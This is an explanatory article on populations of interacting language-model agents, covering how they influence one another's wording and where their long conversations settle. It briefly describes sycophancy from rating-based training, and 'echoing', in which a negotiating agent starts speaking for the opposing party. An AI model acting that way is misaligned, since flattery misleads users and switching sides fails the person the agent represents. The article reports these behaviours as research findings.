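# Societies of interacting language models: how the models influence one another and how to study it

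## What a society of language models is

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the passage and repeats the process to produce an answer, an essay or a computer program. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. At first these models mostly answered people, but they now also answer other models in teams that write software, in simulated towns and on social platforms that exist only for them. Researchers have started to call such populations societies, though they disagree about what a population must have to count as one.

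### Models, agents and memory

*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually train a model before it is used. They pretrain it on a very large body of text, fine-tune it on examples of prompts with good answers, and then adjust it towards answers that people find acceptable. Each stage changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it will write. In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed, though a user can still change the answer a great deal by putting instructions or worked examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

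The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, puts this in one line. A language model is a function without memory,

f(p) → a,

where p is the prompt and a the answer. Here p stands for everything the model has before it when it answers, which is its context: the developer's hidden instructions, the conversation so far, any documents. Nothing carries over from one call to the next. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the software around it sends the earlier messages again, out of the user's sight, along with each new one. The context has a maximum length and long contexts are expensive to process, so the software often has to shorten or summarise what it sends.

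An agent is a language model plus code called a harness. The harness prompts the model, carries out the actions named in its answers (searching the web, running a program, sending a message) and feeds back the results. Repeating this cycle lets the model pursue a task over many steps without a person typing each one. The harness also supplies memory, usually by saving text outside the model and later putting selected pieces back into the context. In Generative Agents, a well-known simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, each of the 25 agents has a running record of its experiences and conversations. The software retrieves entries from the record, prompts the model to draw broader conclusions from them, and plans the agent's next actions accordingly. According to van Duijn and colleagues, agents without this memory and planning system lose coherence within hours of simulated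 time.

Much of what distinguishes one agent from another is text. Two agents that run on the same model differ only in their contexts and in the random sampling of tokens. When an agent receives a message from another agent, the message enters its context alongside its own instructions, as more text for the model to continue.

### Models that program one another

*Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (Lai, Potter and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that language models will "program" one another, whether or not anybody intends it. A prompt shapes a model's response, and as more models operate online, they will read one another's output. Lai and colleagues expect this exchange to produce relationships, groups and what they call AI subjectivities, meaning perspectives, opinions and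 values particular to an agent. They want computer scientists and social scientists to work together to study both the benefits and the risks of these groups.

"Program" is a strong word here, because a sentence in a context only makes some continuations more likely than others, while a line of code has the same effect every time it runs. The effect of a sentence can also be erratic. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a comma in the prompt sometimes determines whether a method works at all. Still, the argument requires only that text from one agent shifts the next agent's behaviour by some amount, and that these shifts add up over many exchanges. Experiments are needed to determine how large the shifts are and whether they add up or cancel out.

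Most earlier groups of agents had little room for such effects, because people designed them closely and gave every agent a role and a task. Lai and colleagues are interested in free-formed collectives, which they define as groups of agents that interact freely "without pre-assigned relationships, roles, contexts, and objectives" and have full autonomy to choose whom they talk to, what they talk about and what they do. Part of the case for such collectives is practical, since people can arrange the cooperation of a few agents by hand, but the effort grows steeply with hundreds or thousands of them.

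No actual system is free in every respect. In Lai and colleagues' demonstration, which used ten copies of one model, the researchers still required agents to send invitations, accept or refuse them, and talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the contrast between assigned and open-ended interaction as a matter of degree, which seems right. They also point out that, however free the agents are, a rule that nobody gave them may have arisen from their interaction, or the model may have retrieved it from the human writing in its training data. For example, agents in a simulated village may divide into farmers, miners and guards because the training data contains many descriptions of villages.

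### Four requirements, and a looser definition

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) give a stricter account in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, naming four properties that a population of agents must have to count as a valid society.

*Individualized objectives.* Each agent pursues its own interests, or those of its user, and could keep doing so when they conflict with the interests of other agents or of the whole system. The objectives need not differ, so traders who all want to maximise their own profit meet this condition. A software team of a planner, an executor and a reviewer does not, because its members have different jobs but exist only to serve the common product.

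*Rules and governance.* The agents act under shared constraints that determine what they may do, what they can see, how disputes are resolved and what happens after a violation. Lee and colleagues give an example that fails this condition, in which independent agents across the open internet each post and negotiate for their own user through whatever channel is available. These agents may interact often, but no common protocol governs them.

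Each agent in a society must be autonomous. Its user can give it a general goal, but it must decide for itself how to pursue that goal. Trading algorithms on a stock exchange have scale, strict rules and competing objectives, but they don't form a society because they carry out strategies that people wrote in advance. Lee and colleagues say that if there is a society on the exchange, its members are the trading firms.

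*Scale and complexity.* A large population has to interact over time and produce patterns that nobody could infer from the individual members. Two or three agents negotiating a price are too few. Commercial chatbots serve enormous numbers of people, but they don't qualify either, because they form no lasting relations with one another. Lee and colleagues do not say how many agents would be enough, and they say the list may be incomplete.

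They conclude that no valid society of AI agents exists yet by this standard. The agents in Generative Agents are autonomous, but they are too few and share cooperative goals. AgentSociety, a simulated city with around 10,000 agents, is large enough, but its agents also share cooperative goals. Agents in market simulations have competing objectives, but often there are only two of them and the protocol is fixed. Moltbook, a social network for agents that Le Monde Informatique dates to late January 2026, comes closest to an open-ended society at scale. However, its public posts do not show whether an agent acted on its own or on a direct instruction from its user, or what goals its user gave it.

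Lee and colleagues' test is hardest to apply to populations that have formed outside laboratories, such as Moltbook's, because two of its four properties, autonomy and individualized objectives, depend on prompts and settings that outsiders rarely see. The test also treats governance inconsistently. Lee and colleagues define governance as constraints that the platform imposes, but they count the designers' fixed rules against AgentSociety, although such rules appear to fit that definition. Lai and colleagues' ideal, a free-formed collective, starts with no assigned objectives and needs no governing rules, so a society could fully meet that ideal and still fail two of Lee and colleagues' requirements.

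Other researchers use the word "society" far more loosely. Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, apply it to groups of up to 129 networks that they organised to caption images or answer questions. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, use it for Moltbook, which they describe as the largest persistent social platform with only AI members. A workable middle course is to call any population of agents a society if they interact repeatedly and affect one another's behaviour.

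Researchers can check whether a system meets this definition from the outside, by looking for the effect. The definition also covers the small controlled experiments, with ten or fifty agents, that supply most of the evidence about cause and effect in this field. These experiments belong because a message in the context can sway a model whether or not the agent has interests of its own. However, "society" then implies less than it does in ordinary speech. Agents that share a goal and run on one model may agree easily for reasons that would not apply to agents working for rival users, so researchers need further tests before extending results from one group to the other.

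### What the agents are for

Much of the confusion over the word "society" comes from grouping together studies with different purposes. Some researchers build groups of agents to get a job done. Zhuge and colleagues had two language models question three image-reading models about a picture and then choose an answer. The group scored 67.42 per cent on a test where the best single model scored 60.3. They also compared a "monarchy", in which one model decided, with a "democracy", in which the members voted, and the monarchy did better. They studied social structure to improve accuracy, so they considered a structure that lowered the score a worse design.

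Other researchers want the agents to stand in for people. They have used AgentSociety to study polarization, the spread of inflammatory messages, universal basic income and hurricanes, all of which would be hard to experiment with in a real city. Such a simulation is useful to the extent that its agents behave as people would, and whether they do is an open question. Van Duijn and colleagues advise treating the results as hypotheses and pre-tests, to be followed by field experiments.

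Lai and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, study the agents themselves. If a population of agents forms cliques or copies bad behaviour, that matters whether or not a human group would do the same, because the agents will be working in the world. These studies therefore treat a departure from human behaviour as a finding, though it would be an error in a simulation of people.

A single system can serve more than one purpose, so what a result shows depends on the question the researcher was asking. AgentVerse is a framework for solving problems with teams of expert agents, but its agents also volunteered to help one another, conformed after criticism and occasionally did damage. Altera's *Project Sid* (2024), which placed agents in the block-building game Minecraft, takes its measures of progress from human history, but its goal is to develop agents that can live alongside people.

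The systems also differ widely in size and in how long they ran:

| System | Setting | Agents | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents (2023) | Simulated town | 25 | Two simulated days |
| Project Sid (2024) | Minecraft | 50–100 in a single society; 500–1,000 across several | Over 4 hours, or 12 in-game days, for the runs with 50 agents |
| Chirper.ai (from April 2023) | Social network resembling X | About 32,000 active in English | 13 months of data, to May 2024 |
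| Moltbook (from January 2026) | Social network resembling Reddit | About 185,000 active | Months; figures as of October 2026 |

The Chirper.ai figures come from Hashemi and Macy (2026), who collected 7 million English posts for *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*. Within months of its launch, the platform had more than 45,000 accounts across all languages, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023). A person creates an account by writing a short description of a character. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the platform then runs the agent automatically on one of a pool of models. At each step, the software gives the agent a list of possible actions, such as posting, replying, following or searching, and a memory of its past actions. The Moltbook count comes from De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), whose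 *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

Agent counts are only roughly comparable. OASIS, a social media simulator, can hold up to a million agents, but not all are active at once and not every action calls a language model. Duration may matter as much as size. Fifty agents interacting for four hours can influence each other many times, while an agent on a large platform may post once and never read a reply.

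### Two channels of influence

One agent can influence another through the other's context or training data. Influence through context is immediate. Agent A writes a message, agent B's harness places it in B's context, and B's next answer depends on it. This changes p but not f in the notation above. The influence lasts as long as the text stays in B's context or B's memory keeps restoring it there, and it reaches only the agents that receive the text.

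Influence through training data is slower but goes deeper, because it changes f itself. Developers may train a later model on text that agents have published, and f is then different for every user and every agent that runs on the new model, including those that never saw the original text. Lai and colleagues sketch how this could happen by accident. A model states a falsehood, a person believes it and repeats it online, and a developer trains a new model on those conversations, which passes the falsehood on to more people. Developers also use this channel on purpose. Plaat and colleagues see the records of agents at work as a new source of training data now that fresh human text is running short, provided that people or automated checks validate and filter them first.

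## How models adapt their wording to a conversation partner

The simplest effect models have on one another through context is a change in wording. When people talk, each tends to pick up some of the other's words, phrases and grammar, which researchers call linguistic convergence. Pairs of language models do something similar. Wording may matter less than plans or opinions, but researchers can measure it by counting words and phrases, and can compare the results with large collections of human conversation.

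### Why people converge

Psychologists have several explanations for why people adapt their wording to a conversation partner, and these make different predictions. One is priming, in which hearing a word or construction makes it easier to produce for a short time afterwards. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) gives the example of someone who hears "I gave you the book" and is then more likely to reply with "you sent your mother the letter" than with "you sent the letter to your mother". Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod argued in 2004 that priming is automatic, so neither speaker has to intend it.

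Communication accommodation theory, which Howard Giles and others developed, gives convergence a social purpose. Speakers adjust their style to their partner, often unconsciously, and people of lower status tend to adjust more, according to the summary by Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*

Other researchers stress that adapting to a partner's wording saves effort. In a classic experiment, two people repeatedly describe abstract shapes to each other. A long first description, such as "the orange shape that resembles a dinosaur", soon shrinks to "the dinosaur". Psychologists call such a temporary agreement between two speakers a conceptual pact.

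If priming alone explains convergence, it should occur with any partner and fade quickly. Accommodation should depend on who the partner is, and a pact about wording should be of little use with someone who was absent when the pair made it. These predictions also help in studying models, because similar wording between models can have any of these causes or none of them.

### From one agent's message to the other's reply

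If agent A sends agent B a chatty message full of contractions, the message enters B's context and shifts the probability of each token in B's reply. B becomes somewhat more likely to open informally than it would after a formal message. An informal opening then makes an informal continuation more likely, because each new token also depends on the ones before it. B's finished reply enters A's context and affects A's next message in the same way.

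When a model adapts its wording to a conversation partner, the shift may be too small to see in any single reply. If the chance of a contraction at some point rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the model will still often write the full form, so the change is visible only in an average over many replies. The model's adapted replies also stay in its context, where they act as further examples of the new style.

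Text alone can carry all of this influence. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran negotiations in which agents exchanged only messages and kept their instructions, tools and reasoning private. Some agents still began to behave like their partners. At least four processes could make one agent's text resemble another's.

One way models adapt their wording is by copying grammatical form. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, tested this with seven base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. They showed each model a sentence containing a phrase such as "gave a toy to a man", followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The student sent the". All seven models completed the second sentence with the same grammatical pattern more often than they did with no first sentence, or with one that lacked the pattern.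 The two sentences shared no important words and little meaning, so a common topic does not explain the result. The effect was generally stronger when the second sentence repeated a noun from the first.

A model can also learn from examples in its context, and its partner's messages can serve as examples even though nobody labelled them as such. If every message so far has answered a question and then asked another, the model's next reply is more likely to do the same, even if it reuses none of the words.

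A model can also adapt its wording by inferring who it is talking to. Text contains clues to its writer's age, expertise and status, and the training data contains many replies to different kinds of people. A model can therefore predict a different reply for a child than for a lawyer without copying either. It also has to predict the right speaker's next line. Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term echoing for failures to do this, such as when a customer's agent booking a hotel room starts to write as if it worked for the hotel. Customer agents echoed more than seller agents, and the researchers tentatively suggest this is because training mostly puts models in the business's role.

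Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. This can produce sycophancy, an excessive tendency to agree. Eberstadt points out that people also judge others more favourably when they seem to behave similarly, so training on ratings might also reward wording similar to the user's. However, Pucci and colleagues found priming in base models, which have not had this training, so convergence does not depend on trained agreeableness, although that may add to it.

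### What happens inside the network

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head, a type of attention head. Attention heads are components, found in most layers of a language model, that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) states the rule that induction heads follow: if the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, predict B.

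The rule takes two steps. Suppose token A was followed by token B earlier in the text. In an earlier layer, one head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of B carries the information that A came before. When A appears again, a head in a later layer attends to the position of B and raises the probability that B comes next. If a partner has written "the kettle is knackered" and the reply has reached "the kettle is", this mechanism makes "knackered" more likely to follow.

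Much of the early evidence on induction heads came from very small models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) recounts that researchers in 2022 saw these heads appear during training at the same time as the models became better at using their context. Removing the heads made the models worse at this. Function-vector heads, a second proposed mechanism, represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates. They would better explain how a model learns from a partner's examples than how it copies a partner's words.

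Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, also found induction heads that copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Models therefore seem to use partly separate mechanisms to repeat a partner's wording and to repeat a partner's point, and could do one without the other.

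This is still far from explaining how models adapt their wording in conversation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes the induction mechanism as more complex in larger networks. Pucci and colleagues leave open which parts of a model produce grammatical priming, and whether repeated words strengthen the repetition of grammar or repeated grammar strengthens the repetition of words.

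Clearing the context removes the partner's influence, because the model's parameters never changed. In some accounts of human priming, by contrast, each sentence a person hears has a small, lasting effect through learning. If the agent has saved the partner's exact messages to memory, rereading them brings back the style, but a short summary may preserve only the content.

### Two agents that each move part of the way

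A small example shows how such shifts add up. Let x and y be the number of contractions that two agents use per thousand words. In each round, x moves a fraction a of the way towards y, and y moves a fraction b of the way towards x:

x′ = x + a(y − x)

y′ = y + b(x − y)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives y′ − x′ = (1 − a − b)(y − x), so the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − a − b in every round. Meanwhile the quantity bx + ay never changes, because x's move adds ab(y − x) to it and y's move takes away the same amount. When the two agents meet at a common value, that value must therefore be

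(b·x₀ + a·y₀)/(a + b),

where x₀ and y₀ are the starting values.

Suppose a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, with x starting at 20 and y at 60. The gap between x and y shrinks to 60 per cent of its previous size each round, and both converge to (0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 60)/0.4 = 50.

| Round | x | y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 32 | 56 | 24 |
| 2 | 39.2 | 53.6 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 43.5 | 52.2 | 8.6 |
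| 10 | 49.8 | 50.1 | 0.2 |

The agent that adapts less has more influence on the result. Here x adapts three times as readily as y, so it moves three-quarters of the distance between them. The order of speaking also matters slightly. If x moves first and y then responds to x's new value, the gap shrinks by a factor of (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.63 per round and the pair settles at about 52.

A model probably adapts more on some features than on others, so it could lead its partner on formatting while following on content. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners' use of bold type and how they ended conversations, while the meaning of its own messages was comparatively flexible.

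The example also leaves out the agents' instructions, which stay in the context throughout. Suppose each agent also moves a fraction c back towards its starting style in every round. The gap then stops shrinking at c/(a + b + c) of its original size. With c = 0.1 that is a fifth, or 8 contractions per thousand words. Two agents can influence each other in every message and still never sound the same. (Where long conversations end up in practice is the subject of the next section.)

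### Pairs of GPT-4o

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, tested whether two agents' grammar becomes more alike as they talk. They created 17 agents from OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions that differed only in the "language persona", a short description of how to write. One agent was to be poetic and evocative, another hesitant and unsure, another straightforward with no filler. They paired every agent with every other one for a total of 136 conversations, all about what makes a day good. Twelve got stuck in repeating patterns, leaving 124 to analyse.

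A parser then broke each sentence into grammar rules, such as one that builds a sentence from a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Kandra and colleagues compared the first 49 per cent of each conversation with the last 49 per cent, dropping the middle to measure lasting adaptation rather than an echo of the previous sentence. They checked whether a rule that one agent used in the last part had been used by its partner in the first part, then made the same check against a speaker in an unrelated conversation. If partners influence each other, the rule should match the partner's earlier use more often than the unrelated speaker's.

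Belonging to the same conversation had an effect of 0.198 in log-odds among the agents, compared with 0.228 when the researchers applied the method to 650 human telephone calls in the Switchboard collection. For a rule of average frequency, that means odds about 22 per cent higher among the agents and 26 per cent higher among the people. The difference is smaller than the margin of error, but the two estimates come from separate statistical models of very different material, so they are only roughly comparable.

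The design rules out some simpler explanations. Kandra and colleagues counted only rules that the other agent had used, since each agent resembles itself, and they removed structures with identical words. All the conversations had the same assigned topic. Two agents can still move to a subtopic of their own, such as food or the weather, which could make some grammatical rules more likely.

For the follow-up, the researchers took one pair, with a "smooth and reassuring" persona and an "analytical and precise" one, and generated 520 conversations. After excluding 14 for repetition, they divided the remaining 506 into sections of 200 words and compared how often the two agents used each rule in each section. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two lists of frequencies, P and Q, with their average M:

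JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ), with Mᵢ = (Pᵢ + Qᵢ)/2.

The sum runs over all the rules. The divergence is zero when the two agents use each rule at the same rate, and with logarithms to base 2 it reaches 1 when they have no rules in common. In a language with only two rules, if one agent uses them 80 and 20 per cent of the time and the other 40 and 60 per cent, the divergence is about 0.12. If the first agent moves to 70 and 30 per cent and the second to 50 and 50, the gap between their rates halves, but the divergence falls to about 0.03, a quarter of its earlier value.

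In the follow-up experiment, the divergence fell throughout the conversations, with the largest drop early on and a fairly steady decline after that. Mutual adaptation would produce this pattern, but the follow-up had no comparison with unrelated conversations. The divergence could also have fallen because both agents drifted from their personas towards GPT-4o's usual style, without either affecting the other. The evidence of influence therefore comes mainly from the first experiment, while the follow-up suggests how quickly the styles approach each other.

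Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, also used Switchboard as a benchmark, but their simulated conversations looked less human. They generated 200 conversations for each of six set-ups, using GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models, and matched the topics and speakers to real calls. The simulated speakers aligned more closely in words, grammar and meaning than the human callers did, and their alignment grew as the conversations went on. Some of the extra alignment may come from habits that both sides shared from the start. The two open models wrote each conversation in one go, so there was no second agent to adapt to. Kandra and colleagues avoided the problem of shared habits by giving their agents different styles and comparing across conversations.

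### Models in place of human speakers

To find out how much convergence is normal, researchers need a person and a model to answer the same message. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) did this in *Do language models accommodate their users?* by replacing one speaker's messages in existing human dialogues with a model's from the sixth turn onwards. They used 707 everyday conversations written for learners of English, 1,000 conversations from film scripts and 1,000 radio interviews. They tested sixteen Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version (further trained to follow requests).

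For message length and for function words, such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions, they scored the match between a reply and the previous message as

1 − |a − b|/(a + b).

Here a and b are the values measured in the two messages, not the fractions in the earlier example. A 10-word reply to a 30-word message scores 1 − 20/40 = 0.5, and a reply of equal length scores 1. The researchers also measured how many proper nouns a reply repeated and how many of its words were new. They compared each model's replies with the original human reply and with a random message from the same collection.

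The models' replies usually matched the previous message more closely than a random message did, and often more closely than the person's reply had. Each measure had 48 comparisons, one for each combination of model and collection. The models significantly exceeded the human level of matching in 79.2 per cent of comparisons for new words, 62.5 per cent for message length and 35.4 per cent for proper nouns.

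Two of these measures need care. Blevins and colleagues describe token novelty as the share of a reply's tokens that did not appear in the previous message, but their formula, |wₜ ∩ wₜ₋₁|/|wₜ|, gives the share that did. The reported scores fit the description, because random messages in the everyday conversations score higher (0.789) than human replies (0.757), as they should if the score measures new words. The formula should therefore be 1 − |wₜ ∩ wₜ₋₁|/|wₜ|, and lower scores mean more convergence. The models' message-length scores for the radio interviews are identical, to five decimal places, to their scores for the film scripts. This looks like a copying error, so the 62.5 per cent figure is less secure.

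Function words are a further problem because two speakers can match by both leaving a word out. The largest base Llama model used fewer quantifiers, such as "some" and "many", than the human speakers did, whether or not the previous message contained one. Since most messages had none, the model's lower use of quantifiers made it look more accommodating than a person.

Larger models were slightly closer to the human level on most measures, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. Instruction tuning mattered more than size. Tuned models generally converged less than their base versions, but they repeated proper nouns more, often well above the human rate. Blevins and colleagues suggest that tuning teaches models to add new information.

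Eberstadt reanalysed the everyday conversations for grammar. With the amount of grammatical structure held constant, the odds that a tuned model reused a rule from the previous message were about 40 per cent lower than for a base model. Base models had roughly two to two and a half times the odds of the human speakers, while three of the eight tuned models did not differ detectably from the humans. Without that control, the result was the opposite, and all eight tuned models shared more rules with the previous message than the human replies or their own base versions did. But they also shared more rules with messages from unrelated conversations, because their replies contained more grammatical structure and so had more chances to match.

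Tuning seems to weaken a model's tendency to reuse its partner's grammar, even though it increases the total overlap. Longer replies can overlap more simply because they contain more text, so comparing a model's long reply with a brief human one can make the model seem to imitate more than it does.

The models in these experiments joined conversations that other people had written, whereas *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) analysed real conversations between people and ChatGPT in eight languages, from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It measured how much more likely a reply was to contain a feature when the previous message contained it. In English, ChatGPT scored about twice as high as its users on function words (0.068 against 0.035) and three times as high on common nouns (0.442 against 0.141). By this measure, ChatGPT adapted to its users more than they adapted to it, which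 makes it the agent with the larger fraction in the two-agent example.

The rates did not consistently rise or fall from turn to turn. This is compatible with Kandra and colleagues' results, since two speakers who each close a constant fraction of the gap between them each turn will still grow more alike.

### Alignment with a partner, or conditioning on a record

These results don't show that models converge for the same reasons people do. Kandra and colleagues describe their own results as adaptation and avoid the words "alignment" and "priming". They suggest that GPT-4o conditions its output on the earlier conversation, which resembles priming in people, except that the model has the exact wording of the whole conversation available. A person forgets most of that wording within moments. The same process may therefore lead a model both to echo the last sentence and to converge slowly with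 its partner over a long conversation.

Blevins and colleagues suggest that pretraining causes this convergence. Models learn from complete documents, many by a single author, and in those documents the style at the beginning is a good guide to the style at the end. A model trained to continue them therefore tends to stay consistent with the preceding text. This explains why base models converge so strongly, without assuming that they are trying to please anyone.

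However, models can evidently use information about who wrote what. When Blevins and colleagues compared a model's first reply with each earlier turn, the reply tended to resemble the turns of the speaker the model had replaced more than those of the other speaker. Human replies showed the same alternation. The models differed from humans mainly on proper nouns, where they relied heavily on the latest message.

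A better test of human-like alignment is whether it depends on a particular partner. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play the shape-describing game and compared them with 42 human pairs. They also built artificial pairs by combining descriptions of the same shape from similar stages of two different games, so that both speakers knew the shape but had no history with each other.

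The odds of human partners sharing vocabulary were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. For GPT-5, whether the pair was real made no clear difference. On average, 97.9 per cent of turns in the real pairs contained shared vocabulary, against 98.2 per cent in the artificial ones. The agents also kept writing long descriptions, of about 59 tokens a turn, while human descriptions shrank to less than a third of their original content.

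The artificial pairs show that most of the 97.9 per cent match rate came from GPT-5 describing the same shapes in the same way, rather than from alignment between partners. However, with a match in almost every turn, the measure could not show an effect of the partner, and the agents had no reason to be brief. They formed nothing like human pacts in this game, but they may still have adapted to each other. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of models can form conventions in this kind of task, as can pairs of people, but mixed pairs did not.

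On balance, conditioning on a long record explains the findings so far without human-like alignment. If so, an agent's style depends more on the text in its context than on its relationship with its partner. A quoted document or a third agent's message in that context could change the agent's style just as its partner's words do.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 are old by the standards of late 2026, and tests on newer models give mixed results. Vijjini and colleagues simulated conversations between agents of different status, such as a school principal and a teacher. They first measured how each role usually spoke to others in the same role. They then counted how many of eight kinds of function word a speaker used at a rate closer to the partner's usual rate than to its own. The count was six or seven for the open models. It was about four for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which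 is what chance would produce if a speaker were equally likely to end up nearer to either rate.

Vijjini and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training favours concise, neutral conversation. The difference between the GPT and open models could also come from the method, because the researchers ran the two GPT models in a separate simulation framework and prompted the open ones directly. Status had little effect in any model. Accommodation theory predicts that people of lower status adapt more, and agents in the junior role did adapt slightly more, but the effect was not statistically significant.

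Echoing, the more serious failure, also varied greatly between models. Depending on the setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 per cent of Shekkizhar and colleagues' sales and booking negotiations, and GPT-5 in 2 to 10 per cent. Echoing typically began after seven or eight turns. More reasoning before each reply barely helped, and explicit instructions to stay in role did not eliminate it. Requiring agents to begin each message by stating their role cut the rate to about 9 per cent across the GPT and Claude models tested.

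An agent can reuse its partner's words and still keep to its own side of a negotiation, so copying words does not by itself lead to echoing. Llama 3.1 models echoed in only about one conversation in ten, yet in Blevins and colleagues' everyday dialogues the tuned versions reused more of the previous message's words than people did.

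## Where long conversations between models settle

When two language models talk to each other for long enough without a task, the conversation often settles into a recognisable state. A given model tends to reach the same kind of state whatever the first message was about. Researchers call these end states attractors, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from many starting points and then stays close to. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl settles at the bottom and returns there after a light push. The starting points that lead to an attractor make up its basin. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) applies the idea to language models but notes that their stable patterns resist disturbance only up to a point. An attractor can also be a cycle. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn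 LLM Conversations* reviews earlier work which found that a model that paraphrases a text, then keeps paraphrasing the result, ends up alternating between two versions.

### How to find an attractor in text

That paper, by Ting-Wen Ko and Jonas Geiping (June 2026), measures where conversations end. Ko and Geiping first turn each message into a vector of 384 numbers, using a small embedding model that gives similar texts similar vectors. Two debates about zoos will have similar vectors simply because both mention animals. For each topic, they therefore subtract the average vector of all its messages from each message's vector. The result reflects how a model talks more than what it talks about.

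A conversation then becomes a path with one point per turn, and the last point is its endpoint. If a model's endpoints on many topics lie close together, and away from those of other models, Ko and Geiping call the region they occupy "attractor-like". A stricter test would be to push a settled conversation out of this region and check whether it returns.

Each debate ran for 20 turns on one of 20 topics, from school uniforms to the death penalty. The instructions placed both agents in an online discussion forum and gave one a belief in favour of the proposal and the other a belief against it. The agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed-play.

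The paper is inconsistent about how many models took part. The abstract gives seven, the methods section lists ten, the self-play scores cover eight, and the mixed-play results cover seven. The drop from ten to eight would make sense if the results merge the two Gemini models and the two Qwen models, or leave out one of each. The drop from eight to seven is Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers could afford to run only in 10-turn self-play. Mixed-play covered 16 of the 21 possible pairs.

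### Four measures and an example

*Basin separation* is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the first model's spread (the average squared distance of its endpoints from their centre).

The other three measures describe mixed-play. Let s_A and s_B be the self-play endpoints of models A and B on some topic, and m_A and m_B their endpoints when they debate each other.

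*Partnerward pull* is how far A has moved along the straight line from its own self-play endpoint to B's:

α_A = (m_A − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|².

A pull of 0 means no movement in that direction, and 1 means that A has gone the whole way. *Dominance* of A over B is α_B − α_A, which is positive when B moves more than A. *Pair contraction* is how much closer together the two models end than they did in self-play:

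C = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|.

Suppose that, in a two-dimensional space, A ends self-play at (0, 0) and B at (10, 0). When they debate each other, A ends at (2, 4) and B at (5, 0). A's pull is 0.2 and B's is 0.5, so A's dominance over B is 0.3. The two endpoints are 5 apart instead of 10, a contraction of 50 per cent. A has also moved 4 units sideways, which pull doesn't measure. Ko and Geiping call this off-axis drift and divide it by the distance between the self-play endpoints, which gives 0.4.

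To illustrate separation, suppose that A's endpoints have a spread of 50 over all topics, B's have a spread of 30, and the two centres are 10 apart. The average squared distance between the sets is then 50 + 30 + 10² = 180. Dividing by A's spread gives A a separation of 180/50 = 3.6.

### Self-play endpoints

| Model | Own spread | Basin separation | Average pull | Mixed-play partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
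| Gemini Flash | 0.072 | 4.08 | 0.540 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.138 | 2.39 | 0.357 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.143 | 2.05 | 0.442 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.300 | 2.31 | 0.266 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.312 | 1.55 | 0.517 | 5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.375 | 1.50 | 0.588 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.384 | 1.81 | 0.665 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.574 | 1.84 | – | 0 |

Separation scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign that a basin is distinct from its nearest neighbour, but the arithmetic in the example shows that this threshold is too low. The numerator always includes the model's own spread, so the score cannot fall below 1, and two models with identical clouds of endpoints would score about 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. For all four, the nearest neighbour was Gemini Flash, whose tight cluster of endpoints lay closer to the other model's centre than that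 model's own endpoints did on average.

The endpoints differ by model, but the models' regions overlap a good deal. Grouping the endpoints by model gave a silhouette score of 0.066. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie nearer to their own group than to any other, so 0.066 is low. Still, randomly shuffling the labels almost never produced a score that high.

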